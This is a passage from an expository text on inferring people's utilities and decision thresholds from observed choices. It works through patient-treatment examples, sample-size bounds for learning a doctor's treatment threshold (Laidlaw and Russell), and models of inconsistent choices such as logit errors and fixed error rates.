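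Unknown trade-offs between utility tables make prediction harder, but the number of tables has no effect by itself. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) proves that any diagram with several additive tables can be converted into one with a single table without changing any strategy's expected utility.

In *Does better weight estimation mean better decisions?*, Shkurina (2026) tested how much choices improve when the weights on criteria are estimated more accurately. Each simulated problem had true weights for three to ten criteria and ten options with random scores on each criterion. A simulated expert ranked the criteria by importance but sometimes swapped adjacent ones. One method turned this ranking directly into weights. A second method then corrected those weights, which typically cut their average error to about a third of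 its original size.

When the expert made few swaps and the scores were weighted and added, the correction raised the share of correctly identified best options from about 75% to between 86% and 92%. With three criteria and many swaps, the share rose from 64% to 83%. The improvement was largest when there were few criteria, because an error in one weight then has a larger effect on the total. These figures are an upper bound for the method, because the simulated expert always knew whether each weight was too high or too low.

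### Later decisions

The value of an early choice depends on what the person will do later, and that can change with their utilities. In the two-decision example, the advantage of a2 is 0.45 times the amount by which reaching s1 is worth more than reaching s2. Because the patient switches from b2 to b1 after s2 once u passes 2/3, this comes to

- 0.135u − 0.045 for u up to 2/3
- 0.135 − 0.135u for u from 2/3 upwards

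It is zero at u = 1/3, rises to a peak of 0.045 at u = 2/3, where the patient is indifferent between b1 and b2 after s2, and falls back to zero at u = 1. The first treatment is therefore easiest to predict for patients with u = 2/3, whose second treatment is hardest to predict.

The bend at 2/3 is typical because each strategy's expected utility is a straight line in u, and the value of the best strategy follows whichever line is highest. That value is therefore made of straight pieces whose slopes increase from left to right. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same shape when the unknowns are the weights on several objectives, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is piecewise linear in these weights. The difference between two such curves can bend either way, so the advantage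 of a2 can rise and then fall.

Thresholds also accumulate as one works backwards. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) proves that, for a parameter describing attitude to risk, the values at which the optimal strategy changes include all those for the later steps, plus any new ones from the current step. In the two-decision example, B has a threshold at 2/3, and A adds thresholds at 1/3 and 1.

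#### When a wrong later prediction matters

An observer can be wrong about the second treatment and still right about the first, as with any estimate between 2/3 and 1 when the true u is 0.6. This changes if a2 has a direct cost. Suppose it is unpleasant enough to lower the patient's utility by 0.03:

| Estimate of u | Predicted choice after s2 | Estimated advantage of a2 at no direct cost | Estimated advantage of a2 at a cost of 0.03 |
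|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | b2 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | b1 (wrong) | 0.0405 | 0.0105 |
| 0.8 | b1 (wrong) | 0.027 | −0.003 |

With the direct cost, an observer who uses the estimate of 0.8 predicts both treatments incorrectly. The observer expects the patient to take b1 after s2 and overrates b1, which makes s2 look better than it is. Because a1 leads to s2 more often than a2 does, the observer also wrongly predicts a1. If the observer knew that the patient would take b2 after s2, the same estimate would give a2 an advantage of 0.033, and the observer would correctly predict a2.

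The direct cost also narrows the range of estimates of u that correctly predict a2. Without it, the estimate can be between 1/3 and 1; with it, the estimate must be between 0.556 and 0.778. The tolerance for underestimating u falls from 0.267 to 0.044.

### More options and finer information

Adding an option can make the best choice harder to predict, even if the new option is only slightly better than the old ones. Suppose a third treatment, b3, becomes available after s2. It leads to no recovery with probability 0.15, partial recovery with probability 0.45 and full recovery with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.45u. It is the best treatment for u between 0.571 and 0.8, so the best choice now changes at these two thresholds instead of only at 2/3.

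A patient with u = 0.6 now takes b3, but its lead over b2 is only 0.01. The observer's estimate can be at most 0.029 too low, whereas before it could be 0.067 too high. However, a patient with u = 2/3, who used to be indifferent, now has a clear favourite. An option that is never best for any u adds no threshold.

More thresholds mean more wrong predictions on average. Suppose u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the estimate is off by 0.02. A single threshold falls between the true value and the estimate about 2% of the time. With ten thresholds spread across the interval, the prediction would be wrong about 20% of the time. The mistakes would usually be less serious, though, because neighbouring options tend to be similar.

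Finer information has a similar effect. Suppose a better test divides s2 into two equally likely results. b2 brings full recovery with probability 0.57 after the first result and 0.63 after the second, instead of 0.6. The chance of no recovery changes to match, and everything else stays the same. The patient now switches to b1 at u = 0.617 after the first result and at u = 0.717 after the second. For a patient with u = 0.6, the largest overestimate that leaves every prediction right falls from 0.067 to 0.017.

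#### Counting strategies

A decision with m options and n situations has m^n possible policies. The two-decision example has 2 × 2² = 8 strategies, but with ten possible test results instead of two, it would have 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048. The number of situations can grow exponentially with the number of relevant observations, as *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) points out. Ten relevant yes-or-no observations produce 1,024 situations, so a decision with two options has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, tested an exact algorithm on random problems with as many as 10⁶⁴ strategies.

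An estimate can be less precise than such numbers suggest. If only one utility is unknown, the expected utility of each of the m options in a given situation is a straight-line function of it, so the best option can change at most m − 1 times as the unknown utility increases. With n possible situations, the last decision therefore has at most n(m − 1) thresholds, which is 1,024 in the example with ten observations. In the two-decision example, only three of the eight strategies are best for some value of u between 0 and 1. For problems with several objectives, the 2014 survey uses the term "convex coverage set" for a set of policies that includes a best one for every weighting of the objectives.

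### When the choice is a quantity

Some decisions are about how much, not which. Suppose a patient chooses the dose x of a painkiller. The relief is worth w per unit, and the side effects grow with the square of the dose, so the patient's expected utility is

wx − x²/2

The best dose is x = w, so any error in an observer's estimate of w, however small, makes the predicted dose wrong. For example, if w is 0.6 and the observer estimates it as 0.7, the observer predicts a dose of 0.7.

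The regret is much more forgiving. A patient who followed the observer's prediction would lose

(estimate of w − true w)² / 2

which is 0.005 for an error of 0.1 and 0.00125 for an error of 0.05. Halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter. Near any smooth peak, regret grows roughly with the square of the error, because expected utility is almost flat there.

The required accuracy also depends on how sharply utility peaks. If the side effects grew five times as fast, the same error of 0.1 in w would shift the predicted dose by only 0.02 and cause a regret of 0.001.

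A continuous choice is the limit of adding more and more options. If the painkiller comes in steps of 0.1, a patient with w = 0.6 takes exactly 0.6, and the observer's estimate of w can be off by almost 0.05 in either direction and still predict this dose. The difference in utility between the best dose and the next best is 0.005. With steps of 0.01, the tolerance shrinks to 0.005 and the utility difference to 0.00005. The tolerance is proportional to the step size, while the utility difference is proportional to the square of the step size.

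A limit on the dose can restore the tolerance for error in the estimate of w. If the maximum dose is 0.5, the patient takes 0.5, and any estimate of w that is at least 0.5 predicts this correctly.

### Utilities that multiply

The rule that predicting a decision requires only the tables downstream of it assumes that utilities are added together. Suppose instead that a patient values their remaining life as the number of years multiplied by their quality, q, on a scale from 0 to 1. An operation would add two years without changing q, but undergoing it is as bad as losing one year in full health. The patient has the operation if 2q > 1, so predicting this choice requires information about q even though the operation doesn't affect it.

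If years and quality were added, an error in q would cancel out, because the operation doesn't affect q. When they are multiplied, q determines how much the extra years are worth. For a patient with q = 0.6, the estimate can be at most 0.1 too low for the predicted choice to be correct. An error in q also has a larger effect when the operation adds more years. Underestimating q by 0.1 lowers the estimated benefit by 0.2 if the operation adds two years, and by 1 if it adds ten.

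An error in one component also changes the tolerance for errors in the other. Suppose the observer thinks the two extra years count as only 1.7 years, perhaps because they are far in the future. The threshold for q then rises from 0.5 to 0.588, so the tolerance for underestimating q falls from 0.1 to 0.012.

Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2016), in *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities*, analyse influence diagrams that allow both adding and multiplying. For two components U1 and U2, their utility function is

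k1U1 + k2U2 + h·k1k2U1U2

where k1 and k2 are weights and h sets the strength of the interaction. If h is zero, the components simply add up. With three components there are seven terms.

In the numerical example, h is 0.9. Leaving the first component aside, a full unit of the third adds 0.4 to the total if the second is at its worst and 0.472 if the second is at its best. An observer who got the second component completely wrong would therefore misjudge the importance of the third by up to 18%.

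The same example shows how much the tolerance for error can differ between two situations at one decision node. In one situation the two options are worth 0.4465 and 0.4460, and in the other they are worth 0.3074 and 0.3755. An entry of 0.8 in the third component's table affects both comparisons. Based on the published numbers, lowering this entry by about 0.001 would reverse the first choice, but no value between 0 and 1 would reverse the second.

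Jensen and Nielsen suggest turning a product of positive utilities into a sum by taking logarithms. This preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes but not necessarily of gambles. An even chance of a product of 1 or 100 has an expected value of 50.5, so it is better than a guaranteed 20. In base-10 logarithms, the gamble averages 1 and the guaranteed outcome is about 1.3, so the preference reverses.

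Bhattacharjya and Shachter point out that changing a person's risk aversion changes every entry in the utility table. A strategy's expected utility is then a curved function of the risk-aversion parameter, so two strategies can tie at more than one value of it. A strategy can therefore be best in two separate ranges of risk aversion, which can't happen when the unknown is a single utility in an additive diagram.

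Shkurina's simulations included a non-additive rule that ranks options by their distance from an ideal option and from the worst possible one. More accurate weights improved results less predictably under this rule than under simple addition. The rule isn't a multiplicative utility function, so this is only indirect evidence about such functions.

### Which features matter most

The six features below are ranked roughly by their effect on the tolerance for error. The first two belong at the top whatever the numbers are. The order of the other four is a judgement, since different numbers could change the size of each effect.

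| Feature | Effect on tolerance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The decision can't affect the utility, directly or through later decisions | Any error is harmless if utilities add up | Mathematical proof |
| The choice is a quantity | No error leaves the prediction exact, except at a limit, but small errors cause very little regret | Derivation |
| The trade-off is close to its threshold | Falls from 300% to 5% in the treatment example | Derivation; in simulations, better weights led to better choices |
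| More options or finer information | Falls from 0.067 to 0.029 or 0.017 for the patient with u = 0.6 | Derivation only |
| Later decisions | Can rise or fall, and a wrong later prediction can spoil an earlier one | Derivation; in the Aalborg simulations, early decisions were harder to predict |
| Utilities that multiply | An error in one component changes the tolerance for another, and utilities the decision can't affect may matter | Derivation; indirect evidence from simulations |

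All of these tests used simulated decision makers, so they show what follows from the models, not how often real decisions are close to a threshold.

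## How many choices must be observed to reach a given precision?

In the two-decision example, further records add nothing once the observer has seen the patient's choices after both test results. For a patient with u = 0.6, there is about a 96% chance that this happens within 11 records.

An observer can learn more if the situations vary. A doctor who sees many patients faces a slightly different probability of illness each time, and the probability at which the doctor starts treating shows how they weigh treating a healthy patient against leaving a sick one untreated. Inverse decision theory studies decisions like these. Its simplest version has only one unknown, so we can calculate how many decisions the observer must see to reach a given precision.

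### Which costs justify a treatment rule?

Inverse decision theory began in cancer screening, with a 2005 thesis by Kalatu Davies at Rice University and related work at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center. Doctors can measure how reliable a test is but find it hard to put a number on the harm of an unnecessary treatment, especially when it involves both health and money. The researchers therefore started from standard practice and looked for the values of such harms that would make it optimal.

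In the standard sequence, a woman with a positive Pap smear has a colposcopy (a close examination of the cervix), then a biopsy if that is positive, and treatment if the biopsy is positive. In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assumed that this sequence was optimal and worked backwards to get linear limits on the costs. They found that anyone who defends the sequence must put the net loss from treating a healthy woman at 1.4 times the extra cost of a biopsy or more, because below that it would be better to skip the biopsy.

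A simplified calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the biopsy is always accurate and causes a loss of b, a share r of women with a positive colposcopy are healthy, and treating a healthy woman causes a loss of L. Treating everyone without a biopsy causes an average loss of rL, so skipping the biopsy is better if L is less than b/r. A limit of 1.4b would mean that r is about 0.71.

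Swartz and colleagues' data on 624 women described the accuracy of the tests, not anyone's preferences. A fixed rule gives the same inequalities no matter how many women doctors treat under it, so the result remains a range of possible losses, like the patient's range for u.

The method can also test the rule itself, by checking whether the costs that would justify it are reasonable. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence in favour of the standard of care. Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), from the same group, concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* that the standard was probably not optimal, and that a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear would be better. If the later paper is right, costs inferred by assuming that the standard was optimal may not reflect what anyone valued.

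### Reducing four costs to one number

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, replaced the fixed rule with a sample of individual decisions. Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack. There are four possible costs:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | C11 | C10 |
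| Don't treat | C01 | C00 |

Let q be the probability of a heart attack, given everything the doctor knows about the patient. Treating has an expected cost of qC11 + (1 − q)C10, and not treating has an expected cost of qC01 + (1 − q)C00. Treating is at least as good when

q(C01 − C11) ≥ (1 − q)(C10 − C00)

which is the same as q ≥ c, where

c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 + C01 − C00 − C11)

The numerator is the extra loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack. The denominator is that loss plus the extra loss from missing a heart attack. As long as the right decision always has a smaller loss than the wrong one, c is between 0 and 1.

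For example, suppose the loss is 20 for treating a patient, whether or not they need it, 100 for missing a heart attack, and 0 for sending a healthy person home. Then c = 20 / (20 + 100 − 0 − 20) = 0.2, so the doctor treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack.

The standard gamble has the same form. Taking the gamble is right if it would succeed, and the costs are the utilities with their signs reversed: 0 for a failed gamble, −1 for a successful one and −u for refusing. The formula gives c = u, so everything below about learning c also applies to learning u from gambles with varying chances of success.

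How much an error in c matters depends on the value of c. With c = 0.2, missing a heart attack is 4 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, and an error of 0.01 in either direction would put this ratio between 3.8 and 4.3. With c = 0.02, the ratio is 49, and the same error could put it anywhere from 32 to 99.

### Deriving the sample size

The observer sees each patient's q and whether the doctor treats them. If the doctor never errs, c must be above the highest q among untreated patients and no higher than the lowest q among treated patients. The observer can pick any value in this range as the estimate of c.

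To guarantee an error of at most ε, it is enough to have seen one patient with q between c − ε and c, and another with q between c and c + ε. Let p be the density of patients near c, so that each of these two bands contains a share pε of all patients. The chance that m patients in a row all miss the upper band is

(1 − pε)^m ≤ e^(−mpε)

and the same limit applies to the lower band. The chance of missing at least one band is therefore at most 2e^(−mpε). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the observer accepts, gives

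m = ln(2/δ) / (pε)

This is the number in Laidlaw and Russell's theorem for optimal decision makers. If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then p = 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the observer needs about 369 decisions (ln(40) / 0.01).

Halving ε doubles the number of decisions that must be observed, while reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 1% only raises it from 369 to 530. These numbers are small by the usual standards of statistics. Estimating a percentage in an opinion poll to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take about 9,600 answers, and halving the error quadruples that number.

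With 369 decisions, every estimate that fits the data is covered, including the worst. An observer who picks the middle of the gap needs only about ln(1/δ) / (2pε) decisions, or 150 here, if the density is roughly constant near c. Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower limit. With fewer than ln(1/(2δ)) / (8pε) decisions, about 29 here, every method fails too often for some decision maker, so no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

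The observer can judge how precise the estimate is without knowing p, because the gap shows how far off the estimate could be. But the observer must know q for every patient, and the doctor must assign the same probabilities.

The theorem also covers an otherwise optimal decision maker who minimises a smooth substitute for the true costs, such as the logistic loss. Laidlaw and Russell show that minimising a suitable substitute leads to the same decisions as minimising the true costs.

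### When the right answer is obvious

If q is always 0 or 1, nobody's decisions reveal c. Every doctor treats patients who are certainly having a heart attack and sends home those who certainly aren't, whether c is 0.01 or 0.99. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, no government would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. A government's decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result reveals more, because it depends on how the government weighs public health against freedom of movement.

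They prove that no method can avoid this problem. Two doctors with c = 0.5 − ε and c = 0.5 + ε, where ε is less than 0.25, produce identical records if every case is obvious. However much data there is, any estimate of c must therefore be wrong by at least ε at least half the time for one of them.

Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose the decision is obvious for 90% of patients, and q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. Then p is 0.1, and the observer needs 3,689 decisions instead of 369, because only the uncertain patients help to locate c.

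### Doctors who ignore information

A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If the observer knows this, they can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given only those two measurements. The rest of the calculation, including the formula for m, stays the same, except that p is now the density of the new probabilities near c.

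Laidlaw and Russell prove this for any known class of rules in which raising c can only change decisions from "treat" to "don't treat". Rules that use a fixed set of measurements meet this condition.

An observer who doesn't know that the doctor ignores the ECG can badly misjudge c. Suppose the doctor's c is 0.2, and a patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack judging by blood pressure and heart rate, but only 5% once the ECG is included. The doctor treats this patient, and the observer concludes that c is at most 0.05. Another patient's chance is 10% without the ECG and 60% with it. The doctor sends this patient home, and the observer concludes that c is above 0.6. These conclusions contradict each other, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong with the model.

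#### When the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores

The observer can also consider several classes of rules at once, such as one for each set of measurements that the doctor might be using. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Laidlaw and Russell prove that a sufficient number of decisions is

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) / p

Here d bounds the richness of the classes taken together. The other new term, α, measures how abruptly the doctor's rule can diverge from the rules in other classes as c changes. For small ε, halving the error now takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

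In some cases, the number of choices needed must grow in proportion to 1/ε². Laidlaw and Russell construct two doctors who use different classes of rules and whose values of c differ by at least 2ε, but who disagree about only a fraction 20pε² of patients. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is one patient in 5,000. They also show that the number of choices needed can grow at least as fast as the square root of d, but leave the exact number as an open problem.

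The richness term grows slowly with the number of possible measurements. If the doctor uses s measurements out of n, the term grows in proportion to s × ln(n), so going from 10 possible measurements to 1,000 roughly triples it.

Without a limit on α, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine c. In another of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, two measurements are always both positive or both negative. A doctor who looks only at the first and has c = 0.4 treats exactly when it is positive, and so does a doctor who looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. Both doctors treat the same patients, so an observer can't tell which value of c a doctor has, however many decisions they see.

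Knowing that the doctor's rule is close to optimal, but not how it falls short, also isn't always enough to identify c, as Laidlaw and Russell prove. For example, a doctor who treats from 20% upwards might have c = 0.2 and be optimal, or have c = 0.25 and treat slightly too often. If an unnecessary treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c, the second doctor's regret averages only 0.00125 per patient when p = 1.

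### Learning c and predicting choices

The density p of patients near c hardly matters to an observer who only wants to predict the doctor's next decision. The prediction is wrong only if the patient's q lies between the true c and the estimate. The share of such patients is about p times the error in c, and the error after m decisions is roughly proportional to 1/(pm). The p cancels, so the misprediction rate falls roughly as 1/m.

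A more exact argument works for any mix of patients. After m decisions, the observer can be wrong only about a patient whose q falls in the gap between the highest untreated probability and the lowest treated one. The next patient falls in this gap only if, among all m + 1 patients, their q is the closest to c from below or from above. All m + 1 patients are equally likely to hold each position, so the next patient falls in the gap with probability at most 2/(m + 1), which is 2% after 99 decisions. An observer who estimates c as the middle of the gap mispredicts about 1/(2m) of the time on average if the density of q is roughly constant near c.

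For a guarantee with 95% confidence, we can repeat the earlier derivation with bands that each contain 1% of patients instead of bands of width 0.01. The answer is again 369, but p no longer appears in it:

| Density of patients near c | Decisions needed to know c to within 0.01 | Decisions needed to predict 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 369 |
| 1 | 369 | 369 |
| 0.1 | 3,689 | 369 |
| 0.01 | 36,889 | 369 |
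| 0 (always obvious) | No number is enough | None |

The third row covers the emergency department where 90% of cases are obvious. After observing 369 decisions by a doctor with c = 0.2, an observer can estimate c only to within about 0.1. An estimate of 0.1 would mean that a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and an estimate of 0.3 would mean it is 2.3 times as bad. Either estimate would still predict about 99% of the doctor's decisions correctly.

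In the first row, by contrast, many patients are borderline. There, 37 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01, but an error of 0.01 could still cause mistakes about 10% of the time.

Regret does depend on the density. The regret from mispredicting a patient is the difference between q and c, on the scale used above. If the observer picks the middle of the gap, the average regret is about 1/(4pm²), so it is ten times larger when p is 0.1 than when p is 1. The observer makes mistakes equally often in both cases, but with fewer borderline patients the gap is wider and the mistakes are more serious. In either case, doubling the number of decisions cuts the average regret to a quarter.

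These guarantees hold only if future patients come from the same source as past ones. If the doctor moves to a clinic where most patients have a q between 0.1 and 0.3, an observer who was 99% accurate in the emergency department could be wrong much of the time.

#### When c itself matters

Some uses require knowing c, not just predicting choices. A hospital might want to know whether its doctors weigh mistakes as its guidelines recommend. If a doctor ignores the ECG, a program that copied the doctor's decisions would ignore it too, while one that knew c could use the ECG and serve the doctor's own aims better.

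Laidlaw and Russell also use c to test for discrimination, by estimating it separately for groups such as patients with and without insurance. Simpler comparisons can mislead. Suppose a doctor treats everyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack, whatever their insurance. Among those treated, 30% of insured patients and 60% of uninsured ones might turn out to have had a heart attack, just because the uninsured cases were more clear-cut. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the doctor applies a stricter standard to uninsured patients.

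Equal values of c are provably enough to satisfy a fairness criterion called group calibration. The criterion requires that a single score and cut-off can describe the decisions, and that people with the same score have the same chance of a heart attack in every group. If two groups have different values of c and some patients lie between those values, the decisions don't meet the criterion.

Each group needs its own sample, so the total sample must be larger. If one patient in ten is uninsured and p = 1 in that group, observing 369 uninsured patients requires about 3,690 patients in all.

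### Choosing the cases

An observer who can choose which cases to show needs far fewer decisions. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) describes a game in which an expert and a computer both score points for bringing the computer's estimate close to the expert's threshold. If the computer starts with no information about the threshold and the expert never errs, their best joint strategy is for the expert to answer honestly and the computer to halve the remaining range of possible thresholds with each case, as the experimenter did with the standard gamble.

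After six answers, the range is 1/64 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the threshold. Passive observation needs 369 decisions for similar precision when p = 1, and 36,889 when p = 0.01. Asking questions has the greatest advantage when borderline cases are rare, because the computer can search old records for them instead of waiting for new ones.

Experts may disagree or give inconsistent answers. Robertson and colleagues treat this as a single expert whose threshold varies at random. The computer asks about the same kind of case several times, takes a majority vote, and moves towards the median threshold.

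Borderline cases are also the hardest to judge. Laidlaw and Russell note that some other methods choose questions that people find easy, but an observer who wants to know c exactly can't avoid the difficult ones. The prenatal testing program described earlier could ask fairly easy questions because it only needed to recommend a good strategy, not find each woman's exact utilities.

### More than one unknown

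When there is a single threshold to find, every borderline case brings the observer closer to the truth, but when the observer knows less about the form of the preferences, even unlimited data may not be enough. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give an example in which someone prefers larger amounts to smaller ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a rival theory, utility is 1 at an amount of 0, falls to 0 at some tiny amount, and then rises steadily to 1 at the maximum. This theory fits every choice if all the amounts on offer are larger than that tiny amount. If the experimenter adds smaller amounts, moving the low point closer to 0 makes the theory fit again, but the theory still ranks an amount of 0 as highly as the maximum.

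Chambers and colleagues exclude such cases with two main conditions. The first requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, tiny changes to the two can make the first option strictly better. This rules out people who are indifferent across a whole region of similar options. The second requires that the limit of any sequence of allowed preferences also be allowed, which the plunging utilities violate.

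Under these conditions, and with a varied enough series of choices, every preference that fits all the data gets closer and closer to the true one. This remains true if the person sometimes errs, as long as they pick the better option more often than the worse one and the experimenter chooses the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. The number of choices needed is then at most proportional to

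ln(1/δ) / r²

where r is the smallest drop in the expected share of choices that fit when the experimenter replaces the true preference with one that is too far from it. It plays a similar role to pε in the formula for the doctor. If hardly any choices would expose a false preference, r is tiny and the experiment must be huge.

This result also requires the class of preferences to have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of choice problems for which the class can explain every possible pattern of answers. For the doctor's threshold it is 1, because no value of c explains treating a patient with a lower q and sending home one with a higher q. Chambers and colleagues cite work by Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique, who showed that the VC dimension is finite for expected utility and for some models of people who dislike unknown probabilities. One of these models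 has two possible states of the world, and the person judges each option by the least favourable of several probability estimates.

A finite VC dimension also means that an observer can learn to predict choices from a limited number of observations, whatever the mix of choice problems, but learning the utilities themselves is harder.

Utilities can be wrong even when the preferences are exactly right. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows this with a series of utility functions that all represent the same preferences but converge to a constant. For our patient, the utilities (0.9, 0.96, 1) and (0.99, 0.996, 1) both correspond to u = 0.6, but continuing the series leads towards (1, 1, 1), under which all outcomes are equally good. Fixing the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 prevents this. For a broad family of models of choices about money, Chambers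 and colleagues prove that utilities on this scale converge to the true ones whenever the preferences do.

They also calculate how quickly the error shrinks when someone chooses between random bundles of d goods and sometimes errs. The utility of a bundle is the equal amount of every good that the person would like just as much. If small changes in a bundle have a limited effect on its utility, and the VC dimension is finite, then the guaranteed error after n choices is proportional to n^(−1/(2d)). The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of goods grows:

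| What the observer wants to learn | Increase in choices that halves the guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| The doctor's c, with a known class of rules | 2 times |
| The doctor's c, with an unknown class of rules | About 4 times |
| Utility of bundles of two goods | 16 times |
| Utility of bundles of three goods | 64 times |
| Utility of bundles of five goods | 1,024 times |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and real problems can need far fewer choices. For expected utility with K outcomes and known probabilities, the VC dimension is K − 1. If choices are error-free, the best general guarantee is an average misprediction rate of about (K − 1)/m after m observed choices. With 25 outcomes, reaching 2% therefore takes about 1,200 choices. Hansen and colleagues' simulations, also with 25 unknown utilities, needed no more than 53 records for the late decision.

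## What if the decision maker makes mistakes?

Suppose a patient with u = 0.6 reaches s2 ten times and chooses b2 nine times and b1 once, by mistake. The choices of b2 imply that u is below 2/3, but the choice of b1 implies that it is above 2/3, so this one mistake leaves the feasible set empty.

Weak inequalities would leave only u = 2/3, the value at which the patient is indifferent between the treatments after s2. If the patient has also chosen each treatment at least once after s1, only the trivial utility function remains. Nielsen and Jensen warned that standard learning methods may find only this function, because real decision makers are rarely consistent.

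A patient with u = 0.6 who follows the logit rule with α = 20 takes b1 after s2 31% of the time, so after five visits to s2 there is an 84% chance that their choices contradict each other. Hansen and colleagues deleted records until the contradiction disappeared. The alternative is to keep every record and allow for mistakes.

### Random mistakes

Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. They proposed two algorithms for learning that function. The first learns from a batch of records, while the second adapts as records arrive, so it suits people whose preferences change. In their tests, both converged towards the true utility function even with very few observations.

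Batch and adaptive learning can lead to opposite conclusions from the same choices. Suppose the patient takes b2 on their first ten visits to s2 and b1 on the next five. An observer who gives every record the same weight counts ten choices against five, and concludes that u is below 2/3 and that the patient slipped five times. If each record instead loses 20% of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the five recent choices weigh 3.4 in total and the ten older ones 1.5, so the observer concludes that u has risen above 2/3. This second observer notices a real change sooner but is also more easily misled by a run of slips.

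#### A fixed error rate

The simplest error model assumes that the patient chooses the worse option with probability ε, whatever the stakes. If ε is 10%, the nine choices of b2 and one of b1 are 9⁸ (about 43 million) times as probable when u is below 2/3 as when it is above. The mistake that emptied the feasible set therefore hardly affects the conclusion about u.

But if the error rate is fixed, choices show only which side of each threshold u is on. A patient with u = 0.4 and one with u = 0.6 make the same mistakes equally often, so even unlimited data would only narrow u to the range from 1/3 to 2/3, the same range as for a patient who makes no mistakes.

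#### Costly mistakes are rarer

Under the logit rule, people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more utility. With α = 20, the patient with u = 0.6 mistakenly takes b1 after s1 only 1.2% of the time, because a mistake there loses them far more utility than one after s2. A single choice after s1 therefore matches their preference there 98.8% of the time, while the majority of 11 choices after s2 does so only 91% of the time.

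The choice of error model can change the estimate of u a great deal. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, and then sees the patient take b1 once:

| Error model | Average u after seeing b1 at s2 | Average u after seeing b1 at s1 |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.83 | No value between 0 and 1 fits |
| Fixed error rate of 10% | 0.74 | 0.50 |
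| Logit, α = 20 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Logit, α = 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The two error rules differ most in the last column. Every patient with u between 0 and 1 prefers b2 after s1, so under a fixed error rate they are all equally likely to make a mistake there, and the mistake gives no information about u. Under the logit rule, the mistake is evidence of a low u, because b2's advantage after s1 is only 0.1 when u is 0 but 0.3 when u is 1. With α = 20, the mistake is 48 times as probable at u = 0 as at u = 1.

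The two models also differ in how they account for small mistakes. After the patient takes b1 at s2, the true value of 0.6 is exactly as plausible as 0.1 under the fixed error rate. Under the logit rule with α = 20, 0.6 is about 280 times as plausible as 0.1, because a patient with u = 0.6 is close to indifferent.

An observer with enough records can tell the two models apart by comparing how often the patient makes mistakes in different situations. If the error rate is fixed, mistakes should be equally frequent after s1 and s2.

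Analysts have long used the logit rule for people whose choices contradict each other. *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* fits it to choices between options with several attributes, including circular choices, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted weights are those that make the observed choices most probable, so circular choices make the fit worse but don't prevent it.

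#### Changing tastes instead of slips

Inconsistent choices are not necessarily mistakes. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) describes two ways to model noisy answers, by adding a random error to each response or by letting the parameters of the utility function vary at random.

The patient's u might vary from visit to visit around an average of 0.6. If it were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.134, it would exceed 2/3 31% of the time, so the patient would take b1 after s2 as often as the logit patient does, but would be choosing what was best for them on each visit. The two explanations differ after s1, where the logit patient mistakenly takes b1 about once in 80 visits. The patient with varying tastes would take b1 there only if u fell below −0.5, which is more than eight standard deviations from its average.

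### Mistakes that repeat

Random mistakes average out over many records, but systematic ones don't. Consider a patient with u = 0.3 who loses their nerve whenever the test result is s2 and takes the cautious treatment, b1. By their own utilities, b2 would be better by 0.22. What they do first depends on whether they see this coming:

| Patient with u = 0.3 | First treatment | After s1 | After s2 | u inferred by assuming no mistakes |
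|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | a1 | b2 | b2 | Between −0.5 and 1/3 |
| Loses their nerve and doesn't foresee it | a1 | b2 | b1 | Above 1 |
| Loses their nerve and foresees it | a2 | b2 | b1 | Between 2/3 and 1 |

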